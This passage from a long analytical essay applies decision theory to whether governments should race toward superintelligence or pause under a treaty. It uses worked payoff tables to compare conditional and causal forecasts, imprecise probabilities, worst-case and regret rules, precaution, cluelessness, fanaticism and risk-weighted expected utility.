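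The panel's forecasts put the risk by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, but a treaty that slowed AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by the same eight percentage points. Progress could also be slow because AI had turned out to be hard to improve, whereas a treaty would hold back something that was still easy to build. It might also leave behind large stocks of chips and some secret projects, so the danger could return quickly if the treaty collapsed.

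### A treaty that follows a disaster

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of catastrophe if the United States and China sign a treaty. A causal forecast gives the chance of catastrophe if they adopted a treaty while everything that led up to it stayed the same. Governments need the causal forecast, and the two forecasts can differ even on whether the risk is higher or lower with a treaty.

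The Harris brothers expect a deal only after a deadly accident. In Shapira's interview with them, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris describes a hypothetical accident that kills two million people. If accidents lead to treaties, futures with a treaty will tend to be those in which AI has already proved dangerous.

To illustrate how this affects a forecast, using invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious accident. A treaty is likely after an accident and unlikely otherwise. In both cases, a treaty halves the risk of a later catastrophe.

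| | Chance | Chance of a treaty | Later catastrophe with a treaty | Later catastrophe without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| No accident | 80% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

The overall chance of a treaty is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%, and three quarters of the futures with a treaty have had an accident. The chance of catastrophe given a treaty is therefore 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16%. Fewer than a tenth of the futures without a treaty have had an accident, and the chance of catastrophe without a treaty is about 11%. A perfectly accurate conditional forecaster would report these two risks, and an official could easily conclude from them that treaties are dangerous.

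The causal calculation uses a 20% chance of an accident in both cases. If the two countries adopted a treaty whether or not an accident occurred, the risk would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%. If they never adopted one, it would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8% = 14.4%. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by about seven percentage points, even though it appears to raise it by five.

The definition of catastrophe can make this worse. The two million deaths in Harris's example would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. If a treaty could come about only after such an accident, a forecaster using that definition would have to put the chance of catastrophe given a treaty at 100%, even if the treaty prevented all further harm.

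The error can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose relations between the two countries are equally likely to be good or bad. Good relations bring a 30% chance of a treaty and a 5% risk of catastrophe, while bad relations bring a 2% chance of a treaty and a 15% risk. Suppose also that the treaty itself has no effect on the risk. The risk is still 5.6% in futures with a treaty and 10.8% in futures without one, so the treaty appears to cut the risk almost in half.

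### Forecasting the effect of a policy

Alexander reports a possible remedy from conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster can make separate forecasts for futures that differ in conditions such as whether there is an accident or whether relations are good, and then compare futures that differ only in whether there is a treaty. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

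The conditions held fixed must come before the treaty. A forecaster who also held the pace of AI progress fixed would leave out much of what a treaty is supposed to change. If the forecaster overlooks a condition that affects both the treaty and the danger, the error remains.

Forecasters may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. When the institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed partly to misunderstand them. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems are better than an average intelligent person, but thought the best superforecasters are still ahead. The institute expects results from a new test within months. Until then, an AI system's success on ordinary political questions does not show how far to trust its forecast of the chance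 of catastrophe under a treaty. This also applies to AIRO, whose launch paper includes preliminary forecasts for different policies.

There is little evidence of how well people can predict a policy's effects. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, and a prediction market has to refund the bets if it doesn't. No market can pay out on a causal question, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other policy.

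The institute plans to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it forward many times with and without the change. They can then compare the decision's true effect with an AI system's forecast. Alexander thinks the gap in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions might be similar in the game and in the real world. If so, the experiment could show whether AI systems can distinguish a policy's effect from the effects of the circumstances that led to the policy. It would not test the accuracy of their estimates of how dangerous superintelligence is or how well a treaty would hold.

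### Six weeks or three days

A pause's effect on timing is easier to model than its effect on risk. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that this is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

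The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. A rule against using new models for AI research would have a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They attribute the short delay to researchers being able to keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Because both estimates come from one model, their agreement adds little support.

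The value of these delays depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. A delay of three days would then reduce it by less than 0.02 percentage points, 126 days by 0.7 points and five years by about eight. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

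The estimate for Anthropic's delay is weak evidence about such an agreement. Anthropic postponed one stage of its work while its competitors and most of its own researchers carried on. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop large training runs everywhere and outlaw much of the research that continued during Anthropic's delay. Multiplying two or three days by the number of companies would miss most of that difference. A unilateral pause could also make a treaty more likely, even if the pause itself bought very little time, by showing other countries that the one pausing is serious about a deal. Lifland favors an American pause on AI research partly because it would send China that signal.

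## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

Nobody has found a way to check an estimate of q, but governments still have to decide whether to race. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without a known probability. When applied to the same figures, some of these rules lead to racing and others lead to a pause.

### Risk and uncertainty

An insurer does not know whose house will burn down, but knows roughly how many will. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can measure. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes his view that risk is so different from the unmeasurable kind that it "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". Knight thought numerical probabilities did not apply when people had no statistics, could not calculate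 the chances in advance, or faced a unique event or a once-and-for-all decision, all of which are true of building the first superintelligence.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) showed that people's choices depend on whether they know the probabilities. In its example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One bet pays $100 if the next ball is red, and another pays $100 if it is black. Most people choose the bet on red. If both bets also pay on yellow, most people choose the black-or-yellow bet, because they know that 60 of the 90 balls would win.

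No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who bets on red instead of black seems to think red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets cannot change that, yet the same person then bets as if black were more likely. Ellsberg concluded that people care about the quality of their information as well as its content, and he called poor information "ambiguous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports another possible explanation, which is that people suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. It also reports experiments in which the pattern was rarer than Ellsberg thought.

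### The case for a single number

Bayesians think a rational person should have one probability for every event, however poor the evidence. Leonard Savage, building on work by Frank Ramsey, proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had such probabilities. Under one axiom, the sure-thing principle, people should ignore any event in which both options pay the same. In the urn, a yellow ball pays nothing in either of the first two bets and $100 in both of the others, so it should not affect either choice. The usual choices break this rule. Ellsberg reported that many people, including Savage himself, stood by these choices after thinking them over.

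Ellsberg also imagined an impatient Bayesian arguing with a cautious person. The Bayesian complains that the best estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so worrying about them again counts them twice. The cautious person replies that they would bet pennies on their best estimate, but want to know more when the stakes are high.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, and that an official can say only that q, the probability that racing ends in catastrophe, is between 2% and 30%. If the rival is certain to pause, pausing is worth 0 and racing is worth 1 − 10q, which ranges from +0.8 to −2.0. The break-even probability of 10% lies within the official's range, so comparing expected values doesn't determine whether racing or pausing is better.

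A Bayesian official would average over the range. If every percentage between 2% and 30% is equally likely, the average is 16%, racing is worth −0.6, and the official should pause. A colleague who also wants to favor no part of the range might instead express the probability as one in N and treat every N from about 3 to 50 as equally likely. The average probability is then 5.8%, racing is worth +0.42, and the colleague should race.

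Greaves describes the same difficulty in *Cluelessness*, using a book drawn from a shelf. If you know nothing about the book's color, you might give red a 50% chance because the cover is either red or not red, or a 10% chance because you can think of ten colors. A Bayesian can reply that the officials should think harder about which values of q are plausible. That may help, but reflection cannot make up for missing information, as Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*.

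### A range of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a belief better represented by a range or set of probabilities than by a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the set as a committee, with each member holding one precise opinion that fits the evidence. In the example, one member puts q at 2%, another at 30%, and others at every value in between. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended such beliefs, arguing that a precise number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in Elga 2010, *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*).

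If every member of the committee prefers the same option, the official should choose it. When members disagree, Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits any option that at least one member ranks first. It permits both racing and pausing when the rival is certain to pause.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defends a more permissive rule, maximality, which forbids an option only if all the members rank the same alternative above it. The two rules can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose that a partial slowdown is worth half as much as racing at every value of q, minus 0.1 for the burden of running it. Racing is better than the slowdown if q is below 12%, and pausing is better if q is above 8%, so no member ranks the slowdown first and Levi's rule forbids it. Maximality permits it because the members do not all rank the same alternative above it. Mogensen accepts that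 permitting an option no member ranks first is a fault, but he thinks Levi's rule has a worse one, because it forbids the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn.

More evidence could bring the committee to agreement. A good safety test result would have to be about 3.9 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is dangerous to bring even the most worried member below 10%. A bad result would have to be about 5.4 times as likely if the AI is dangerous as if it is safe to bring even the least worried member above 10%. Weaker results would leave the members divided. If an official claims to know nothing about q, so that the range runs from 0 to 100%, no amount of evidence would narrow it, because each result moves the members along the range without changing its ends.

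### Worst cases and regrets

Officials who want an answer from a divided committee need a rule for deciding whose opinion counts. The best known one comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986). Officials who follow it find the lowest expected value that any committee member would give each option, then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. The paper proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if they followed this worst-case rule. One of the axioms is a preference for hedging. For example, if an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, a bet on red could be hopeless, and so could a bet on black, but someone who tosses a coin to pick the color has an even chance of winning whatever the mix.

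Savage discussed a different rule, minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the best option's outcome in the circumstances that actually occur. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the rival is certain to pause, pausing is the better choice under both rules. The lowest value of pausing is 0, compared with −2.0 for racing. The largest regret from pausing is 0.8, which occurs if q is 2%, while the largest regret from racing is 2.0, which occurs if q is 30%.

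Now suppose the rival might cheat. If it does build, racing is worth −9q and pausing is worth −1 − 8q.

| | Racing | Pausing | Regret from racing | Regret from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses, q = 2% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rival pauses, q = 30% | −2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Rival builds, q = 2% | −0.18 | −1.16 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Rival builds, q = 30% | −2.70 | −3.40 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Worst case | −2.70 | −3.40 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

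Racing is now the better choice under the worst-case rule, because a country that pauses while its rival builds faces the same danger and also loses the race, but minimax regret still favors pausing. q, the prize and the catastrophe have not changed. Advice to "be cautious" therefore doesn't determine whether to race or pause until someone has listed the possible states of the world.

It also matters whether the list contains expected values or final outcomes. If the rival might build, catastrophe could follow whatever the country does, so the worst final outcome of both options is −9. The worst-case rule therefore gives a tie when applied only to final outcomes.

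In the table, the rival's chance of pausing can be anything from 0 to 100%. If inspectors or spies could establish that this chance is at least 26%, pausing would again have the better worst case. An official who follows this rule could therefore choose to pause without proof that the rival is complying.

Both rules depend heavily on the ends of the range, which are often the least reliable part. In the table, minimax regret favors pausing only because the range for q extends above about 20%. If the upper end of that range were 19%, racing would have the smaller maximum regret. A single forecaster whose estimate is a few points above the rest could therefore change the decision.

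Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can also reverse the ranking of the others. In the earlier case of a rival that is certain to pause, suppose the government could enter an all-out race for world domination, with three times the prize and one and a half times the risk of an ordinary race. If q is 2% for an ordinary race, the all-out race is worth 2.64, so the largest regret from pausing rises to 2.64. The largest regret is 2.4 for the all-out race and still 2.0 for an ordinary race, so the rule switches from pausing to an ordinary race. Defenders of the rule can say that a missed opportunity is a reason for regret, but it is odd for a government to abandon a pause because of a policy it has rejected.

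Mogensen objects that the worst-case rule requires extreme pessimism, which rationality should at most permit. Ellsberg had proposed a compromise that takes a weighted average of an option's value on the best estimate and its value in the worst case. The more one trusts the best estimate, the more weight it gets. If the rival is certain to pause and the best estimate of q is 5%, racing is worth 0.5 on the best estimate and −2.0 in the worst case. Under this rule, the official should race only if the best estimate gets more than 80% of the weight.

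Lack of confidence can also favor racing. Suppose the best estimates are a q of 15% and a 70% chance that the rival pauses, but the official cannot rule out anything in the table. Pausing is slightly better on the best estimates, at −0.66 compared with −0.76, but racing is better in the worst case. The official should pause only if the best estimates get more than about 88% of the weight.

Ellsberg expected his rule to favor familiar policies over new ones, because people usually think they know the risks of carrying on as before. He added that this confidence may come from ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". Supporters of the AI race and supporters of a treaty can both claim to defend the familiar, since governments are used to competition between companies and everyone is used to a world without superintelligence.

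*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses both unanimity and pessimism. It calls a choice objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. In the example, when the rival might cheat, racing is subjectively rational, but neither option is objectively rational. An official who races on this basis has a defensible reason, but cannot expect to convince a colleague who is less pessimistic about the rival.

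### Policies that do tolerably well everywhere

A government choosing between two fixed policies can also look for a third that avoids the worst failures of both. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making, which planners have used for problems such as water supply and climate change. Analysts test a policy under many models and assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They want a policy that does tolerably well in most of the models, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

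A staged agreement is one such policy. Both countries pause, inspectors check compliance, and each country can resume if the other cheats. In the example, suppose inspectors catch a cheating rival early enough for the country to rejoin the race with a 40% chance of winning, and monitoring lowers the value of every outcome by 0.05. The agreement is worth −0.05 if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, it is worth −0.43 at a q of 2% and −2.89 at a q of 30%.

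This option is not the best in any row of the table, but it is never more than 0.85 below the best, while pausing can be 0.98 below and racing 2.0 below, so it comes first under minimax regret. It comes a close second under the worst-case rule, because its worst case is only slightly worse than racing's. An official who does not know which rule to follow could therefore reasonably choose it.

The result depends on how quickly the inspectors detect cheating. If they were so slow that the country had only a 10% chance of winning when it rejoined the race, the agreement's worst case would fall to −3.31, almost as bad as an unconditional pause. Reversibility also has a drawback that these figures don't include. A country that can leave the treaty quickly when its rival cheats can also leave quickly when it wants to cheat, so making exit easy could lower the chance that the rival complies.

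Robust decision making requires the analyst to choose the models and decide how large a shortfall is tolerable. If the tolerable shortfall in this example were 1.0, an unconditional pause would also pass, and if it were 0.5, none of the three policies would. The method is more useful for finding what would make a policy fail than for settling disagreements about which failures are tolerable.

### Precaution when both options are dangerous

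Under precautionary principles, governments should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. The crudest form forbids any policy that might lead to disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this is paralyzing, because there are usually risks on every side. With AI, it would rule out both racing, which might end in a loss of control, and pausing, which might let a rival that cheats dominate the world. Even a pause that everyone kept would delay better medicine, and people would die whom it could have saved.

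The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle, with conditions taken from John Rawls. Under this principle, decision-makers should choose the option with the best worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, the other options could have unacceptable results, and they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Gardiner also restricts the principle to realistic threats, so that nobody can invoke it by inventing a disaster.

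These conditions fit the first version of the example fairly well. If the rival is certain to pause, a pause guarantees 0, and the alternative might end in catastrophe. The conditions fit much less well if the rival might cheat, because then no option guarantees an acceptable result. Verification therefore makes a treaty safer and also helps create the circumstances in which the precautionary argument for a treaty applies.

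The condition about gains is also controversial. Someone who thinks superintelligence could give people now alive another 1,400 years of life, as Bostrom supposes, cares a great deal about giving up that gain. Gardiner's principle is more persuasive to people who are content with the world as it is, or who expect a pause to delay the benefits without losing them.

Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also count the precautions' costs and the new risks they create. This comes close to requiring officials to consider the table's columns for both racing and pausing. An official who considers only one column leaves out the risks of the other option, which are the risks Sunstein's objection is about.

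### Effects that nobody can foresee

All the rules so far assume that the official can at least list the outcomes. But any action has effects too far in the future to predict, and these might outweigh the effects that people considered. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Mogensen's example is Johann Kühberger, a priest who said he had rescued Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

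Greaves argues that many such cases, which she calls simple cluelessness, are harmless. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. The total of many random effects tends to grow with their number, so these effects probably won't cancel out, and helping her could easily turn out much better or much worse than walking on. But you have no reason to expect the effects to favor one choice over the other, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value.

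In complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions, and those reasons are not symmetric. Greaves thinks this problem is real, because nobody can treat such effects as equally likely to help or harm. A halt to AI development looks like an example. The halt gives safety researchers more time, but it might also let chips accumulate and make a later race faster, and these effects need not be equal.

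Mogensen shows that the problem might extend to a choice between two charities. One grants wishes to seriously ill children and spends about $7,500 per child. The other distributes bed nets against malaria and, according to the evaluator GiveWell, can do as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. On these figures alone, the nets look much better. But saving lives also affects population, economic growth and, very slightly, the risk of human extinction, and the evidence does not show in which direction. For someone who counts the whole future equally, even a tiny change in that risk could outweigh everything else. Mogensen therefore thinks some reasonable probabilities favor the wishes. If so, maximality does not require such a person to prefer the nets.

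He doubts that work aimed directly at the far future, including efforts to reduce the danger from AI, avoids the problem, because there is so little evidence that such work succeeds. He is still inclined to believe the usual recommendations. He claims only that he cannot find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

Other philosophers disagree about where the difficulty comes from. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so even the old lady's case is more troubling than Greaves thinks. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, explains cluelessness without using imprecise probabilities. If he is right, a Bayesian cannot escape cluelessness just by using precise ones.

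Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument further by considering what he calls unawareness. People fail to think of many possible outcomes and have only a vague idea of others, such as "AI takes over", which covers futures of very different value. He argues that to prefer one action to another based on all their consequences for everyone, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up those consequences, would give the first action the higher expected value. He thinks our understanding is too coarse to provide such a reason for any pair of actions.

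DiGiovanni argues that there is no reason to assume the unknown effects are exactly as likely to be good as bad, and so to ignore them, because each newly discovered possibility changes what people should expect of the ones still undiscovered. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that, if the standard is the verdict of a better-informed judge, people may be able to reach that verdict indirectly, without adding up the consequences themselves. Other critics reject the standard as too demanding and would start from whichever reasons for and against a particular action people can assess.

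Their objection is stronger for a treaty than for bed nets. Bed nets change the risk of extinction by accident and by an unknown, minute amount, so any other minute effect could outweigh that change. A treaty is meant to change the risk directly, and its supporters expect a reduction of several percentage points. An unforeseen effect would have to be about as large to reverse the conclusion. But the objection works only if there is good reason to expect a large reduction, and the estimates of that reduction are mostly guesses.

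Cluelessness also matters less to a government that mainly cares about its own citizens over the next few decades. DiGiovanni directs the argument at people who try to count everyone's welfare across all of time and space, and accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide them. But such a government still faces some unawareness, since superintelligence could produce surprises well within those decades.

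### Indecision and changes of course

The most obvious drawback of using a range of probabilities instead of a single number is indecision. If maximality permits both racing and pausing, it does not tell an official which to choose. Some philosophers think this accurately describes the official's position. Seamus Bradley, who considered how such rules would apply to climate policy, concluded that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

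Being unable to decide between two options is different from thinking them equally good. Someone who is indifferent will choose whichever option improves slightly. In the example with a rival that is certain to pause, adding 0.1 to the value of pausing does not settle the choice, because the value of racing could still be anywhere from −2.0 to +0.8. Small concessions in a negotiation may therefore fail to persuade a government that cannot decide, even though they would persuade an indifferent one.

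A more serious objection is that imprecise beliefs permit a series of choices that is certain to leave someone worse off than another series they could have chosen. Elga imagines two bets, offered one right after the other. The first loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but someone whose probability for the event ranges widely enough may decline both. Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities.

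A government could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it is racing and decides to prepare for a pause, and the preparation lowers its payoff by 0.1. Maximality permits this because, even after subtracting 0.1 from the value of pausing, neither pausing nor racing is better at every q in the range. A year later, new officials decide to resume racing, which maximality also permits. The government has returned to its original policy and is 0.1 worse off, whatever q is.

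Chandler replied that Elga's requirement was too strong, and that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker one. The worst-case rule, for example, leads to the right choice if people think ahead. Someone who has accepted the first bet will accept the second to remove the risk of losing $10, and someone who foresees this will accept the first. Elga later acknowledged that a rule of this kind avoids his objection. Other philosophers think a rule can legitimately permit people to decline both bets, as long as it does not require them to.

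But the worst-case rule has a problem with new information, which can make a probability less precise. Suppose a friend takes a statement about which you know nothing and its opposite, and writes whichever is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. The friend paints over the heads and tails marks and tosses the coin. Before you look, the chance of heads is exactly 50%. If you then see the statement face up, the coin has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. You have no idea which, so your probability of heads has spread from 50% to anything between 0 and 100%. The same happens if you see the opposite.

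Philosophers call this dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler explain in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* that critics think it conflicts with the principle that people should wait for relevant information if waiting costs nothing. Mogensen notes that the worst-case rule may require someone to pay to avoid free information. An official who followed the rule strictly might refuse to look at the result of a safety test, because every possible result would make the worst case look worse.

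A government can avoid some of these losses by choosing a plan for the whole sequence of decisions and keeping to it. In the example, it would prepare for a pause only after deciding when it would resume racing and what evidence would justify doing so. Keeping to a plan is harder for a state than for one person, because the officials who carry it out are often not the ones who made it. A treaty that requires countries to give notice and reasons before withdrawing would make it harder for new officials to abandon the plan just because doing so is still permissible under the original uncertainty.

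## Small probabilities, vast stakes and aversion to risk

An official who learned the exact value of q could still doubt that the option with the highest expected value is the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and aversion to risk among the main challenges to the theory, alongside imprecise probabilities. If value has no upper limit, a big enough prize can justify a gamble on it, however unlikely it is. Many people also care about how badly a choice could turn out, not only about its average result. Rough estimates add a statistical problem, because the option they rank highest is usually worse than its estimate.

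### A tiny chance of a vast prize

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead promises to repay Blaise Pascal by magic if he hands over his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected repayment is 100 happy days, which is more than the one the wallet is worth, so Pascal, who maximizes expected happy days, hands it over.

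Earlier in the conversation, when the mugger is offering money, Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 of getting 100 livres back, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000. If his probability always fell as fast as the promise grew, no offer could tempt him. He gets into trouble later, when he names one probability for any promise at all and then lets the mugger pick the promise. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest that Pascal can also ignore the offer if refusing it carries equally remote chances of equally large rewards, for instance from other muggers.

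Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that for any sure good, however large, and any chance, however small, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, as when each additional happy life is taken to add the same amount.

Most people take this as a sign that the theory has gone wrong. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that their intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment he cites, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to conclusions harder to believe than fanaticism.

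*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid favouring tiny chances of enormous payoffs. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

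There are only three ways to respond. A "reckless" theory accepts all the swaps. A "timid" theory rejects at least one, and so refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

### The costs of refusing

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. If no outcome can be more than a million times as good as keeping the wallet, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance can never be worth giving up the wallet. But an upper limit makes people oddly cautious about ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone for whom 10 billion happy years is already close to the limit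 could prefer the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

A limit also makes the value of helping people now depend on how much good the universe already contains. The ranking of two policies could reverse because life in ancient Egypt was better than historians thought, although neither policy affects ancient Egypt. Wilkinson shows that dropping the limit does not remove the problem for someone who still rejects fanaticism. Such a person must sometimes prefer a long shot while unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know they would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists found.

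Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by this argument or a related one by Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. Weaker versions of the principles, restricted to simple gambles, can still support fanaticism.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it requires a threshold, and any threshold produces strange results for probabilities close to it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a gamble with a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than one with a probability just above it of creating a single good life.

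Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore small probabilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Whether a probability is small enough to ignore also depends on how someone describes the possibilities. A 10% risk of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years is a risk of about one in 35,000 each day. A company that ignored any risk below one in 10,000 could then ignore this one every day for the whole ten years.

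Recklessness also has unwelcome implications. Take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it can yield, and a winner would always want to exchange the prize for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a version of this problem, and that, on weak further assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. They do not claim to know which of the unwelcome options is correct.

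### Which AI decisions depend on tiny chances

None of this counts against restraint when q is between 1% and 20%. Ordinary serious dangers have odds in this range, and someone who would ignore a 1% risk of extinction because it is small makes the insurance mistake that Wilkinson describes. The chance that an attempt at a treaty prevents catastrophe doesn't have to be tiny either. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, and success would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, the attempt lowers the risk by half a percentage point, or one in 200.

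The objection matters more when the case for a halt depends mainly on the value of the far future. On the impersonal view, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of extinction by only two in a hundred million, although roughly 600 million people would die during it at present death rates, and new medicine might have saved many of them. An official can reject that trade as fanatical and still accept a halt that lowers the risk by ten percentage points. Petra Kosonen goes further and argues that people should still care about the far future even if they ignore very small probabilities (*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*).

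Tiny chances also arise when one person decides whether to do something about AI. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about humanity's future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than on magic.

An action can be worth taking even if its chance of success is minute. Suppose a citizen's campaigning has a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about a treaty that lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 0.8 lives on average, not counting future people. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such causes to voting, where one ballot almost never decides the result but a great deal depends on the result. If 100 million citizens each had this one-in-a-billion chance, together they would have nearly a 10%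 chance of getting the treaty, which they would lose if each ignored their own chance because it was so small. Governments and leading AI companies have much more influence than a single citizen, so they can't excuse themselves by claiming that theirs is negligible.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Many people would take 30 extra years of healthy life for certain over a coin toss between 100 years and none, even if they value every year equally. Someone maximizing expected value would choose the coin toss, because it gives 50 years on average. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks taking the certain 30 years can be rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, the right choice depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as their values and probabilities.

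The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. For two outcomes, it is

worst value + r(p) × (best value − worst value),

where p is the chance of the better outcome. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) is simply p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², a 50% chance of doing better gets a weight of only 25%, so the coin toss is worth 25 years and the certain 30 are better.

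If a country's rival is certain to pause, breaking the pause gives the country W with probability 1 − q and −D with probability q. With W at 1 and D at 9, breaking the pause is worth −9 + 10(1 − q)². Keeping it is worth 0, so the two are equal when (1 − q)² is 0.9, or q is about 5.1%. Without risk aversion, the break-even probability is 10%. The table gives the results for other stakes and for a more risk-averse weighting, p³.

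| Stakes | No risk aversion | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 99W | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| D = 9W | 10% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| D = W | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| W = 34D (launching now or never, counting life-years) | 97% | 83% | 69% |

When catastrophe is much worse than winning is good, squaring the weights roughly halves the acceptable risk. Raising the ratio of D to W from 9 to 99 reduces it more. Risk aversion also does little to discourage building superintelligence if one accepts Bostrom's 2026 figures for people now alive, because on those figures not building it means giving up almost everything.

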